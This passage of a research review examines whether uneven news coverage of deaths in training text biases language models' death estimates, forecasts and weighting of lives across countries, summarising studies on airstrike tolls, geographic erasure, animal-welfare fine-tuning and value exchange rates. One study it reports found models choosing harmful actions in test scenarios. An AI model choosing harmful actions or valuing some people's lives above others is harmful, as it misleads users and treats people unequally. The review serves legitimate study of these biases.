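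Filters also choose between pages on the same topic. Wettig and colleagues tested how much this matters by copying each filter's mix of topics and formats but picking the pages within each category at random. For FineWeb-Edu, the mix alone reproduced 84 percent of the filter's average gain on test questions. For DCLM-fasttext it reproduced only 35 percent, so most of that filter's gain came from its choice of individual pages.

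In an invented example, a collection has 1,000 pages about murders and 100 about heart disease, and a filter keeps 10 percent of the murder pages and 30 percent of the heart disease pages. The ratio of murder pages to heart disease pages falls from ten to one to about three to one. A filter that favors long crime features could raise the ratio instead.

The mix of languages in the training text matters because the attention a country's deaths get depends on who is writing, as Fetzer and Garg found. The more of the text is in English, the more a model learns from the priorities of people who write in English. In Common Crawl's news collection, 44 percent of articles are in English, according to *Comparison of Common Crawl News & GDELT* (2026).

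The same comparison covered two collections of world news over six months. Common Crawl's collection gathered about 104 million articles, and that of GDELT, the news-monitoring project, gathered about 96 million. They shared only 4,626 websites, out of more than 63,000 in GDELT, and only one website was among the ten largest sources in both. Attention per death in one collection may therefore be a poor guide to attention per death in the other.

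### How often countries appear

*Geographical Erasure in Language Generation* (Schwöbel, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2023) measured whether language models mention countries in proportion to their populations. The researchers gave ten base models the start of a sentence, such as "I live in", and recorded the probability that each of 127 countries came next. They compared these probabilities with each country's share of the world's English speakers, because the models were trained on English text.

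GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gave "I live in Canada" nine times the probability of "I live in Pakistan". Pakistan has almost four times as many English speakers as Canada, so the sentence about Canada got about 35 times as much probability per English speaker.

Schwöbel and colleagues call a country *erased* if its share of English speakers is more than three times its share of the model's probability. They measure the total amount of erasure by adding up

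p_true · ln(p_true / p)

over the erased countries, where p_true is the share of English speakers and p is the model's probability. A country with 10 percent of the speakers and 2 percent of the probability adds 0.1 × ln(5), or about 0.16. The logarithm makes the measure sensitive to how many times too low the probability is, and multiplying by p_true gives more weight to countries with more speakers.

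Across 955 wordings of the prompt, 105 of the countries were not erased in any model. Nigeria, Pakistan, Uganda, Madagascar and Eswatini were erased in all ten. Model size made little difference. The models' probabilities closely matched how often each country's name occurred in the training text, which is good evidence that the text was a main source of the gaps. Further training to reduce erasure succeeded with little loss in writing quality.

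A model that gives Pakistan a low probability after "I live in" may be correctly predicting who writes that phrase, since English speakers in Pakistan may write less online than Canadians do. The number of times a country is mentioned also doesn't measure its attention per death, because text could mention a country rarely but nearly always in connection with a famine, or mention it constantly in articles about football.

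To measure attention per death in a whole training collection, someone would have to find the passages about deaths, match them to events or causes, and divide by mortality figures that include unreported deaths. Nobody seems to have published such a measurement. In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, Poli Nemkova urges developers to document what fraction of their training text discusses each conflict zone. Outside researchers could already take this first step for open collections such as FineWeb.

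### Reporting bias

Reporting bias would distort even an archive of everything people have ever written. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Gordon and Van Durme named the problem and measured it in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. The word "murdered" appeared about four times as often as "breathed", and the phrase "was late" appeared fifteen times as often as "was on time".

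Their figures on crashes can be used to calculate something close to attention per death. The last column below divides the number of times each kind of crash appears in the web text by the number of such crashes in the United States in 2006.

| Vehicle | Crashes | Mentions | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Plane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

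A plane crash got about 2,700 times as many mentions as a motorcycle crash and 18,000 times as many as a car crash. These ratios are rough because the mentions refer to crashes in any year and any country, including fictional ones, while the crash figures cover one country in one year. The gap in mentions per death would also be smaller, since a plane crash can kill hundreds of people, but no plausible correction would remove a gap this large.

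Gordon and Van Durme propose that people leave out what readers already know but write more about what they value, even when it is unsurprising. A report on a forest fire will mention the people who died but probably not the chipmunks. So text contains some information about value, and the difference in value between people and chipmunks is great enough to see easily. But surprise, access and closeness could produce the whole gap in coverage between victims in two countries.

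Text also contains clues that let a reader correct for the bias. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs, and a report that a driver hit a tree but wasn't hurt suggests that drivers who hit trees often are. For causes of death, the correction can be explicit, because health writers often say that heart disease is the leading killer. A program that only counts words will miss these clues. Early researchers tested whether language models did better than counting.

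### From small models to larger ones

The first results were discouraging. In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi (2020) tested BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, which are tiny by current standards. They used American statistics to estimate how often various things happen to a person in a lifetime, from blinking to being murdered, and compared these frequencies with the probabilities the models gave to verbs in sentences such as "The person is ___".

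The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the mismatch. It is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Simple word counts from the web scored 2.94, RoBERTa scored 3.08, and BERT and GPT-2 both scored 3.77, so all three models were further from reality than the counts. The models were better than the counts on some everyday actions, such as eating, but exaggerated rare events such as dying even more.

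What the models exaggerated seemed to depend on their training text. RoBERTa, trained on web text, overestimated how common murder and arrest are. BERT, trained on Wikipedia, overestimated how common dying is, perhaps because so many Wikipedia articles are about dead people. GPT-2's stories also tended towards drama. When a man in one story received a parking ticket, two versions of the model had him arrested.

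However, people rarely write "the person is breathing", so a good predictor of text should give it a low probability even if the model has learned that living people breathe. The web counts also came from a different collection of text than the ones the models had trained on. The finding that models amplified the bias in their training text is therefore less certain than Shwartz and Choi make it sound.

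Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues used a test less open to the first objection in *Event knowledge in large language models*. They gave base models pairs of sentences with the same words in a different order and checked which sentence the models assigned the higher probability. When one event was possible and the other wasn't, as with a teacher buying a laptop and a laptop buying a teacher, the models assigned the possible event the higher probability 96 percent of the time. When both were possible but one was unlikely, as with a nanny tutoring a boy and a boy tutoring a nanny, they assigned the more likely event the higher probability only 78 percent of the time. People got 95 percent of these pairs right, and guessing would get 50 percent.

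Estimating causes of death is more like the second task. People die of both shark bites and diabetes, and the difficulty is knowing how much more common deaths from diabetes are. The gap between models and people was smaller for larger models. The largest one tested, with 30 billion parameters, scored 84 percent on the unlikely events.

In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022), Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues found a case in which model size made a much bigger difference. "Green banana" is a more common phrase in books than "yellow banana", because readers already know that bananas are usually yellow. The researchers asked models for the typical colours of 521 objects. For objects with one typical colour, the colour that appeared most often beside the object's name in books was correct 44 percent of the time, and the small models did no better. With five worked examples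 in the prompt, GPT-3 got 82 percent right and Google's PaLM got 81 percent.

As PaLM grew from 8 billion to 540 billion parameters, its answers moved closer to people's judgments and slightly further from the word counts, as one would expect if it used the clues in a text as well as the counts. Without worked examples in the prompt, PaLM got only 53 percent right.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that longer passages may state the right colours, in which case the large models may just have memorised them better. That would hardly matter for causes of death, since a model that has memorised an official table has the right answer. But official tables that cover American heart disease deaths often have no equivalent for a landslide in a remote valley or an attack on a village. We should expect models to do better on the general causes of death that statisticians count than on individual events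 that few people wrote about.

### A missing test

If heavy coverage inflates a model's estimates of how many people die of each cause, its errors should grow with attention per death. A researcher could fit the equation

ln(estimated deaths / actual deaths) = a + b · ln(attention per death)

to a list of causes. If b is zero, attention doesn't affect the estimates. If b is one, the estimates are proportional to coverage.

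The New York Times figures from Our World in Data show how much b would matter. Heart disease kills about 31 times as many Americans as homicide, but each homicide gets about 450 times as much attention as each heart disease death. If b were one, the model would make an easily noticed error, estimating that homicide kills 14 times as many people as heart disease. The error would also be easy to notice if b were one half, because the model would estimate that heart disease kills only 1.5 times as many people as homicide.

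No such test of models seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, although it would be easy to run. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) benchmarks cognitive bias and has a group of tests called "Information Processing & Salience". In its comparison of three models, this group measured whether a model's choice depended on the order of the options, not whether the model thought murder was more common than it is. The choice depended on the order in 30 percent of cases for GPT-4o-mini, 56 percent for Llama-3.3-70B and 66 percent for Qwen2.5-72B.

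### Death tolls of airstrikes in two languages

In the closest study of death estimates, *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025) asked GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, how many people had died in individual airstrikes. They randomly selected 50 Israeli strikes on Palestinians and 50 Turkish strikes on Kurds from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program's record of violent events. Each question gave the attacker, date and place, such as the Nuseirat refugee camp on 21 August 2014.

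The researchers asked about the Israeli strikes in Hebrew and Arabic, and about the Turkish strikes in Turkish and Kurdish. They asked each question 50 times in each language, with enough randomness for the answers to vary, and used GPT-3.5 itself to translate the questions and answers. Native speakers checked a sample.

The estimates were 34 percent lower in Hebrew than in Arabic, with an uncertainty of 11 points either way, and 33 percent lower in Turkish than in Kurdish, with an uncertainty of 12 points. The percentages need some care because Steinert and Kazenwadel divided each gap by the average of the two estimates:

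(1/N) · Σ (Arabic − Hebrew) / ½(Arabic + Hebrew)

N is the number of strikes for which GPT-3.5 gave death tolls in both languages. If the two estimates for a strike average 100, a gap of 34 percent means that the Arabic estimate is 117 and the Hebrew estimate is 83, which is 29 percent lower than the Arabic one.

These figures leave out answers that denied the attack or described a different one. They were much more common in the attacker's language, with 50 in Hebrew compared with 7 in Arabic, and 52 in Turkish compared with none in Kurdish. Counting them as zero deaths would raise the average gap to more than 50 percent.

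The descriptions also differed. When Steinert and Kazenwadel asked what had happened in each strike, the Arabic answers mentioned civilian casualties more than twice as often as the Hebrew ones, and dead children six times as often. The Hebrew answers used the word "terrorist" more than six times as often as the Arabic ones.

In both conflicts, the estimates were higher in the language of the people under attack. A shortage of text in one language can't by itself explain both gaps, because Arabic has far more speakers than Hebrew, while Kurdish has far fewer than Turkish.

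Biased press reporting is a more obvious explanation, and Steinert and Kazenwadel tested part of it. They searched a news archive for Arabic reports from the day of each Israeli strike and the following three days, and extracted the death tolls by hand. These tolls matched those in the Uppsala record, which relies largely on international media. GPT-3.5 gave higher tolls than the press whether it was asked in Arabic or Hebrew, though its Hebrew estimates were lower and, on average, closer to the reported tolls. So the model didn't learn its inflated numbers for these strikes from the Arabic press.

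Steinert and Kazenwadel think the model was giving death tolls from other attacks. A question about a little-known strike on a refugee camp shares many words with articles about famous strikes, so a model that relies on which words occur together may produce the toll of a famous strike or the running total for a whole war. Attacks often become famous because they killed many people, so these tolls would tend to be too high. In the attacker's language, there may be few such tolls to repeat, and the model is more likely to deny the attack or describe something else.

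One error in the Turkish answers fits this account very well. When asked about Turkish strikes on Kurds, GPT-3.5 repeatedly described 13 dead Turkish soldiers in a cave. In February 2021, Turkey had accused Kurdish militants of executing 13 Turkish captives in a cave in Iraq, and the killings were big news in Turkey. The Turkish press had barely covered deaths from the strikes. Steinert and Kazenwadel found a Turkish report with a death toll for only one of the 50 strikes, and it listed one death where the Uppsala record listed five.

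The rest of the evidence that the model borrows death tolls from famous attacks is indirect. The news analysis shows that the model's numbers were wrong, but it doesn't trace each wrong number to a famous attack. The archive also had no Hebrew or Kurdish newspapers, so Steinert and Kazenwadel couldn't compare the press on both sides of either conflict.

The model overestimated the deaths in attacks that got little coverage, and it may have done so by filling in missing death tolls with numbers from heavily covered attacks. If so, heavy coverage of a few attacks distorts a model's beliefs about the others. An obscure attack can get very little attention per death in the training text and still have its death toll overstated in the model's answers.

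GPT-3.5 is an old model, but a smaller test with GPT-4, on ten strikes from each conflict, found differences in the same direction. GPT-4 gave precise numbers less often. Current assistants can also search the web, which should help most with events that have been reliably reported.

### Forecasts for 22 conflict zones

*The Limits of LLM Forecasting* relates news coverage to models' predictions about war. For 22 countries from January 2020 to February 2026, Nemkova divided the number of conflict-related news articles in GDELT by the number of events in ACLED, a database of political violence and protests. The ratio ranged from 0.29 articles per event in Myanmar to 63.9 in Israel, about 220 times as many. Ukraine had the most articles, 1.1 million, but also the most events, so its ratio was only 4.2.

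The ratios measure attention per event, which can differ a lot from attention per death because a protest and a massacre each count as one event. The extreme ratios also include countries with hardly any fighting, such as Poland, where much of the coverage was about refugees from Ukraine. Nemkova treats the articles as English-language and uses them as a stand-in for the models' training text, which outsiders can't see. But only 36 percent of GDELT's articles are in English, according to *Comparison of Common Crawl News & GDELT*, and GDELT shares few websites with Common Crawl's news collection. The ratios probably get the broad order of countries right, but the gaps in the training text could be much larger or smaller.

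Nemkova then asked two post-trained models, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, whether conflict deaths in a country would rise more than 30 percent above their recent level during a given 30-day period. The models received only the country's name and the dates. The final comparison used 660 cases, 30 for each country, and deaths rose by that much in 132 of them.

As a baseline, Nemkova used a logistic regression, a simple statistical formula that estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Nemkova fitted it to 968 earlier cases, using eleven facts about recent violence, such as the number of deaths and whether they were increasing, but no information about which country each case came from.

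The scores are F1 scores, calculated as 2PR/(P + R), where precision (P) is the share of "yes" forecasts that were right and recall (R) is the share of real escalations that the models predicted. A perfect forecaster scores 1. The table groups countries by articles per event. The last two rows are from a second experiment, in which the models also received monthly counts of violent events.

| Forecaster | Up to 2 articles per event | 2 to 10 | More than 10 | All |
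|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 0.403 | 0.366 | 0.080 | 0.333 |
| Logistic regression | 0.400 | 0.408 | 0.370 | 0.402 |
| Llama | 0.403 | 0.386 | 0.100 | 0.374 |
| GPT-4o | 0.323 | 0.356 | 0.000 | 0.333 |
| Llama with event counts | 0.342 | 0.212 | 0.150 | 0.252 |
| GPT-4o with event counts | 0.167 | 0.165 | 0.188 | 0.168 |

The regression beat both models overall. In the seven countries with the least coverage, Llama forecast an escalation in all 210 cases, so its score there is the same as that of always answering "yes". In the four countries with the most coverage, GPT-4o never forecast an escalation, so it missed all five that occurred. Nemkova concludes that the models sort countries into types instead of forecasting what will happen in them.

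That description is probably right, but the models could do little else. The regression's inputs included the number of people who had died in the past few weeks. The models weren't given that number, although Nemkova writes that they had all the information the regression had. Unless a model has memorized events from the period, it can only forecast from a country's general reputation, so giving the same answer every month is quite reasonable. An F1 score also gives no credit for correct "no" answers, so a forecaster who can't tell the months apart does best by always answering "yes".

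### Whether thin coverage made the forecasts worse

Both models' raw F1 scores were far higher in the least-covered countries than in the most-covered ones. F1 depends on how often escalations happen, so the higher scores don't show that the models were more skilled there. Always answering "yes" scores 2p/(1 + p), where p is the share of cases with an escalation. This gives 0.403 in the least-covered countries, where 53 of the 210 cases had an escalation, and 0.080 in the most-covered ones, where 5 of the 120 did.

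A fairer comparison subtracts the "always yes" score from each model's score. GPT-4o scored 0.080 below "always yes" in both the least-covered and most-covered countries, and 0.010 below it in the middle group. Llama matched it in the least-covered countries and scored 0.020 above it in the other two groups. The most-covered group had only five escalations, so these numbers are no evidence that coverage improved the forecasts.

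The country results imply that Llama also forecast an escalation in every case for Israel, Palestine and Ukraine, which all had more articles per event than any of the seven least-covered countries. It seems to have responded to a country's reputation for war, regardless of how much coverage the country received. GPT-4o's answers varied among the neglected countries. It forecast an escalation in every case for Myanmar and Burkina Faso, but in only about 9 of the 30 cases for Somalia.

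In a second experiment, Nemkova tested whether more information would help by adding the number of violent events in each of three earlier months to the prompt. Both models' scores rose in the most-covered countries and fell everywhere else. In the least-covered countries, only 19 percent of GPT-4o's "yes" forecasts were right, below the 25 percent expected from random guessing. Llama's results there were less bad than its F1 score suggests. Its "yes" forecasts were right 30 percent of the time, up from 25 percent and about the same as the regression's, but it made far fewer of them and caught only 40 percent of the escalations.

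The regression still had better data. It used death and event counts from the weeks just before each forecast, while the models got only event counts, which ended before those weeks began. Nemkova acknowledges both differences and leaves open whether models would do better with the same data. A fair test would give the regression and the models the same data and include newer models that reason at length before answering.

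The study is good evidence that these two models forecast escalation poorly in this setup. The evidence that uneven coverage was the reason is weak, and Nemkova accepts that the study can't establish a causal effect of training text.

### Misdirected help with equal weights

Factual errors like these can misdirect help even if every life counts equally. Suppose an aid agency divides its money between two towns in proportion to the deaths in recent airstrikes. The strikes killed equal numbers of people, but the agency asks GPT-3.5 about one in Arabic and the other in Hebrew, and gets estimates of 117 and 83 deaths. The town it asked about in Arabic then receives 41 percent more money, entirely because of the language of the question.

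Forecasts can also fail the agency by not distinguishing between countries. If it has one spare surgical team and asks Llama which of the seven least-covered countries will need the team next month, Llama will forecast an escalation in all seven. About three in four of those forecasts will be wrong. The agency will have no way of telling which, and weighting the seven populations equally won't help it choose.

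The agency could solve the airstrike problem by looking up both tolls and putting them in the prompt. The forecasts may be harder to fix, because in the countries with the least coverage, both models scored lower when given event counts. An agency would need to check that extra data improves a model's forecasts before relying on them.

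## Whether description or moral assertion in training text changes a model's values

A typical news report on a flood gives the place, the death toll and the damage, but rarely discusses how much the victims' lives are worth. The attention hypothesis therefore requires that models can learn value weights from how often text describes deaths, not only from what writers say about right and wrong.

The experiments closest to this question are about animals. Several come from Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, a research group that wants AI models to take animal welfare more seriously.

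### Ten features of writing about animals

In *Assert, don't describe*, Brazilek and Dunn (2026) tested which features of writing about animal welfare change a model's stance. They used 1,000 pairs of short passages, 100 for each of ten features. The passages in a pair share a topic and are meant to differ in only one feature. In a pair about animals trapped in ventilation shafts, for example, one passage says there is a "moral duty" to free them and that neglecting them is cruelty. The other mentions a protocol for removing them and the risk of contamination.

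For each feature, Brazilek and Dunn fine-tuned (further trained) one copy of a base model on the 100 passages with the feature and another copy on the 100 without it. They did this with two base models, Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion), using five random seeds for each to vary the randomness in training. This produced 200 fine-tuned models.

The test had 50 questions, each with two ready-made answers. One answer sided with the animals. The other acknowledged the concern for their welfare but reached a different conclusion, for example that the trade-off was acceptable. Both used nearly the same words about animal welfare, so a model couldn't favour one just because its vocabulary had become familiar. The score for each question is

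(average log-probability per token of the pro-welfare answer) − (the same average for the other answer)

Before fine-tuning, Llama's average score was 0.774, which means it gave a typical token of the pro-welfare answer about 2.2 times (e^0.774) the probability of a token in the other answer.

The table shows the score after training on passages with each feature, minus the score after training on passages without it. An asterisk marks a difference that was not statistically significant.

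| Feature | Llama (1 billion) | Mistral (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | +0.192 | +0.013* |
| Moral vocabulary | +0.174 | +0.073 |
| Emotion words | +0.171 | +0.043* |
| Evaluative claims | +0.164 | +0.039* |
| Narrative structure | +0.162 | +0.029 |
| Severe harm | +0.103 | +0.110 |
| Events happening now | +0.069 | +0.069 |
| First-person perspective | +0.003* | no significant effect |
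| Concrete sensory detail | −0.064 | −0.072 |
| Hedging | −0.142 | −0.095 |

Brazilek and Dunn conclude that a model learns a position from text that asserts it, but learns only about the scene from text that describes one. If they are right, thousands of neutral reports about earthquakes in one country might do little to raise the value a model puts on the people there.

Some of the features fit this conclusion badly, though. A description of severe harm, such as an animal bleeding from deep lacerations, makes no moral claim, yet passages with such descriptions strengthened the stance more than passages about unharmed animals did, and this was the largest effect on Mistral. The concreteness passages compare two kinds of description. In one, a crew member feels cold steel and hears claws scraping, and in the other the crew member "perceived the animal's movement". Neither version takes a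 moral position, so the −0.064 doesn't measure whether assertion works better than description. The certainty passages express certainty about facts, such as whether sensors have confirmed that an animal is there, and news reports also state many facts with certainty.

Like the passages that strengthened the stance, vivid news tells stories, uses emotional words and dwells on terrible injuries. The style of coverage could therefore affect a model's values even if the amount doesn't. Style differed in coverage of the Gaza war, for example, where the Western outlets used individual stories more for Israeli civilians.

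A positive number in the table can also mean only that one kind of passage lowered a model's score less than the other. Llama originally scored 0.774, but it scored 0.688 after training on the certain passages and 0.496 after training on the uncertain ones. Moral vocabulary, however, raised its score to 0.891. Both base models already favoured the pro-welfare answer on 48 of the 50 questions, so the experiment mostly measures how well different kinds of writing preserve an existing stance.

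Fine-tuning Mistral on even the procedural passages without moral vocabulary raised its score from 0.594 to 0.680. Plain text about animals may have strengthened the model's stance a little. But Brazilek and Dunn didn't fine-tune any models on unrelated text, so we can't rule out that any 100 short passages would have done the same.

Several of the effects were much smaller on Mistral. Brazilek and Dunn suspect that 100 passages are barely enough to change a model of that size. That doesn't explain why the effect of certainty almost vanished while the effect of hedging, which is nearly the same feature in reverse, shrank by only a third. The exact wording of the passages may matter more than labels like "certainty" and "hedging" suggest.

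The experiment's biggest limitation as a test of the attention hypothesis is that it varies the style of the passages but not their number. Every model trained on 100 passages, so the results don't show whether 1,000 descriptions of suffering would change a model's values more than 100 would. The experiment also measures concern for animals in general, whereas a value weight compares one group with another.

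### Predicting an argument and agreeing with it

A companion study, *Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026), examined 125 real Wikipedia edits by the Pro-Animal Wikipedians. These volunteers add sourced material on animal welfare to articles about restaurants, supermarkets, politicians and similar subjects.

One method estimates which training documents are most relevant to a model's predictions. For questions about animal welfare, 68 percent of the documents ranked in the top five were sections that the volunteers had edited, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. For other questions about the same companies and people, the figure was 52 percent. A second method estimates how much worse a model's predictions would become without a given document. When it ranked 118 edited passages and 118 random Wikipedia passages by their influence on the animal welfare questions,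 the top ten were all edited passages with each of five random seeds.

Brazilek and colleagues also fine-tuned a small Llama model on the edits and measured its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. Perplexity on animal welfare text fell from 11.9 to 8.4. It was 12.4 when they fine-tuned the model on the random passages instead.

These results show, unsurprisingly, that the edits help a model predict writing about animal welfare. But a model can predict a view without adopting it, as with rankings of lives. Training on egg producers' defences of battery cages would probably also lower perplexity on text about animal welfare, because much of the vocabulary is the same. Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge that they measured prediction, not what a chatbot says in conversation, although the paper's subtitle refers to "LLM values".

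Brazilek and Dunn ran into this problem when they first used perplexity as their measure. Moral vocabulary and hedging seemed to have strong effects, but when they rewrote the passages so that both versions shared the same words about animal welfare, the effects nearly disappeared. The models had been learning vocabulary, so Brazilek and Dunn switched to comparing answers.

The text that most improves a model's predictions may differ from the text that most changes its preferences. The Wikipedia edits with the most influence on prediction tended to contain concrete, dated facts, such as a supermarket's commitment to cage-free eggs by 2027. Ordinary news is full of such facts, so it could teach a model a lot about a disaster while doing little to change how much the model values the victims.

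Brazilek and colleagues argue that the edits' influence would be only two to five times weaker in the largest models, based on a comparison of the sizes of whole pretraining collections. But they measured that influence by fine-tuning on 236 passages, half of which were edits. The edits would make up a tiny share of a collection of trillions of tokens, so their influence could be diluted far more than they estimate.

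### Whether values survive post-training

Unequal coverage could lead a base model to weight lives unequally, and post-training could then remove the difference. Nobody has tested this for the value of human lives, but several experiments have tracked other values through post-training.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) compared models with 6.9 billion parameters whose training text differed in how it portrayed AI systems. The models chose between a safe and a harmful action in thousands of scenarios. The model trained on ordinary web text chose the harmful action 45 percent of the time. Adding synthetic documents in which AI systems behaved well, at about 1 percent of the training text, reduced this to 9 percent. After both models received the same post-training and were instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the gap narrowed to 25 points, with rates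 of 34 and 9 percent.

Documents in which AI systems behaved badly had a much smaller effect, raising the rate from 45 to 51 percent, and only on questions that resembled the documents. After post-training, the model trained on these documents chose harmful actions less often than the one trained on ordinary text. So more text about a behaviour doesn't reliably produce more of it. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences.

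Their documents also described how AI systems act, which gave the models a role to copy when they had to act as AI systems in the test. A report about earthquake victims doesn't provide such a role.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) came closer to separating description from moral commentary in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They trained one model on an ordinary collection of documents and another on the same documents with short first-person reflections inserted into about a tenth of them. The reflections were comments on the preceding text in light of a written set of values, and they added only about half a percent to the total text. After the same post-training, the model trained with reflections from the start ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the comparison model ranked learning and creativity highest.

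This is good evidence that moral commentary can change a model's values beyond the effect of the underlying descriptions. The descriptions may also have an effect, but this comparison can't measure it because both models were trained on them. Timing also mattered, since adding the same reflections only in the last stage of pretraining did not change the ranking. The benefits shrank when the post-training answers didn't express the same values as the reflections.

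The subject of post-training can greatly affect whether a model keeps the values it learned earlier. Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, started with a Llama model that had trained on 3,000 synthetic documents about compassion for animals. The model scored 60.2 percent on 30 English questions that test reasoning about animal welfare. Fine-tuning on general helpfulness examples lowered the score to 35.7 percent. Fine-tuning on the same number of coding examples gave 65.2 percent, not significantly different from the original score. Developers train assistants heavily on helpfulness, so this result is a reason to doubt that values from pretraining usually survive intact.

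In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained a model on documents that described respected institutions considering animal welfare and getting better results, without ever telling the reader to care about animals. The model scored 76.8 percent on an earlier version of the same test, compared with 40.4 percent for a model trained on questions with compassionate answers.

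Explicit moral commands are therefore not necessary, but this text was far from neutral. It presented concern for animals as wise and claimed that helpful AI systems naturally develop empathy. The documents also contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens as the compassionate answers. The advantage had disappeared after 5,000 examples of ordinary instruction training, when the scores were 52.2 and 51.7 percent. The paper nonetheless says in its list of contributions that the gains survive later fine-tuning.

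Models trained on documents about animals also became more compassionate towards humans than models trained on documents about urban density, even though the animal documents never mentioned humans. A similar spillover would be a problem for the attention hypothesis, because if training on text about deaths in one country made a model value people everywhere more, it could leave the exchange rates between lives in different countries unchanged.

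Ordinary pretraining can leave lasting differences too. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined the scoring systems that guide reinforcement learning, which developers usually build from existing language models. When the researchers asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, reward models built from Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual goals, such as "freedom", while those built from Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love". The pretrained models already differed in this way. Training both kinds of reward model on the same human preferences narrowed the gap, but substantially reducing it took about 100,000 comparisons between answers. The researchers didn't trace the difference to particular training text, and favouring the word "love" doesn't show that a model gives some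 people's lives more weight.

Other research suggests that post-training plays a larger role. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, found that fine-tuning on example answers largely set models' stances on political topics. One dataset raised a small Llama model's chance of being neutral on immigration by 38 percentage points, while another raised it by only 1 point. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* reports that the values of Olmo-3, an open model, changed most when its developers trained it on instructions and preferences. Developers could therefore probably reduce an imbalance in how a model values different lives by training it on answers that treat lives equally, but they would need to check that the change carried over to the model's choices.

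### An experiment on attention per death

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that varies the attention per death that different groups of people receive in training text and then measures how much weight a model gives their lives.

The most similar experiment concerns facts rather than values. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison in Language Models*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained small models on text that either mentioned a few countries far more than the rest, as ordinary writing does, or mentioned all countries about equally. They then asked the models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Early in training, models given the uneven text tended to choose whichever country appeared in it more often. This tendency was much weaker when mentions were equal, which is good evidence that unequal frequency caused it.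 With enough examples of the task, the models learned to compare the countries correctly, although they stayed more accurate when the right answer was the more common name.

Frequency can therefore affect which country a model picks without affecting what it values. A much larger model, OLMo-2 32B, showed the same tendency early in training, even on most questions that asked for the *smaller* of two things. A model like this might name the same country when asked whom to save and when asked whom to let die. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) similarly found that most reward models gave common words higher scores both as answers about the best thing and as answers about the worst thing. A test of value weights should include both kinds of question.

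Suppose floods kill 1,000 people in each of two invented countries, A and B. One model is trained on 1,000 articles about the deaths in A and 100 about the deaths in B, a second on the reverse, and a comparison model on 550 articles about each. All three are trained on the same number of articles about floods, but for the first two, one country gets ten times as much attention per death as the other.

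The researchers would need to keep several other things the same:

- **Facts about the deaths.** The articles should give both countries the same death toll, cause of death and level of wealth, and the researchers should check that the models believe the tolls are equal.
- **Style.** Articles about A and B should contain the same proportions of moral vocabulary, emotion, individual stories and severe injuries.
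- **Familiarity.** Extra articles about sport or weather in the less-covered country should make both countries' names equally common. Otherwise, the researchers couldn't separate the effect of reading about deaths from the effect of seeing a name often.
- **Post-training.** Every model should get the same post-training, with measurements before and after it.

The models would then choose many times between certainly saving some number of people in A and some number in B from the same danger. The researchers could calculate exchange rates from these choices, as *Utility Engineering* (2025) does for existing models, and fit

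ln(weight of a life in A / weight of a life in B) = a + b · ln(attention per death in A / attention per death in B)

If a is zero and b is one, tenfold attention makes a life count ten times as much, as the strict reading of the attention hypothesis predicts. If b is one half, it makes a life count about three times as much, which fits only the looser reading. If b is zero, attention has no effect. The researchers could also use equal numbers of articles about each country and add moral statements to those about one country, to compare the effect of assertion with that of frequency.

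Using invented countries avoids the influence of what a model has already learned about real ones, but the model might treat them as fiction. Chan and colleagues point out that in real text, equalizing how often countries are mentioned can also change the subject matter, for example by replacing pages about American politics with pages about fruit in Madagascar.

Fine-tuning existing models would take little computing time, but a null result would be hard to interpret. Minder and colleagues found that text added late in pretraining failed to change value priorities that the same text changed when it was present from the start. Training from scratch would be a better test, but it would take much more computing time. Each model in the experiment by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips.

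## How models choose between lives in different countries

No one has yet run an experiment with invented countries, so the most direct evidence on value weights comes from asking existing models to choose between people in real countries. These choices can't isolate the effect of media coverage, because real countries differ in many other ways, but they can show whether the weights follow the order that the attention hypothesis predicts.

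The best-known results come from *Utility Engineering*, by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety. Their method led to the claim that GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, values one Nigerian life as much as about 20 American lives.

### From forced choices to exchange rates

Mazeika and colleagues first described two outcomes to a model, such as saving one person from Nigeria from terminal illness and saving ten people from the United States, and asked which state of the world it would prefer. The model had to answer "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times, and they put the outcomes in both orders. A model with no preference often gives the same letter every time, whichever outcome it stands for, and averaging over both orders turns those answers into an even split.

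They then give each outcome a *utility*, a number that is higher the more often the model chooses that outcome over others. They assume that the utility varies randomly from one answer to the next, around a mean μ with a standard deviation σ. The chance that the model chooses x over y is then

Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Equal means give a 50 percent chance, and a wider gap between the means brings the chance closer to 0 or 100.

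For each country, the mean utility rises with the logarithm of the number of people saved, so they fit a curve:

U(N) = a·ln(N) + b

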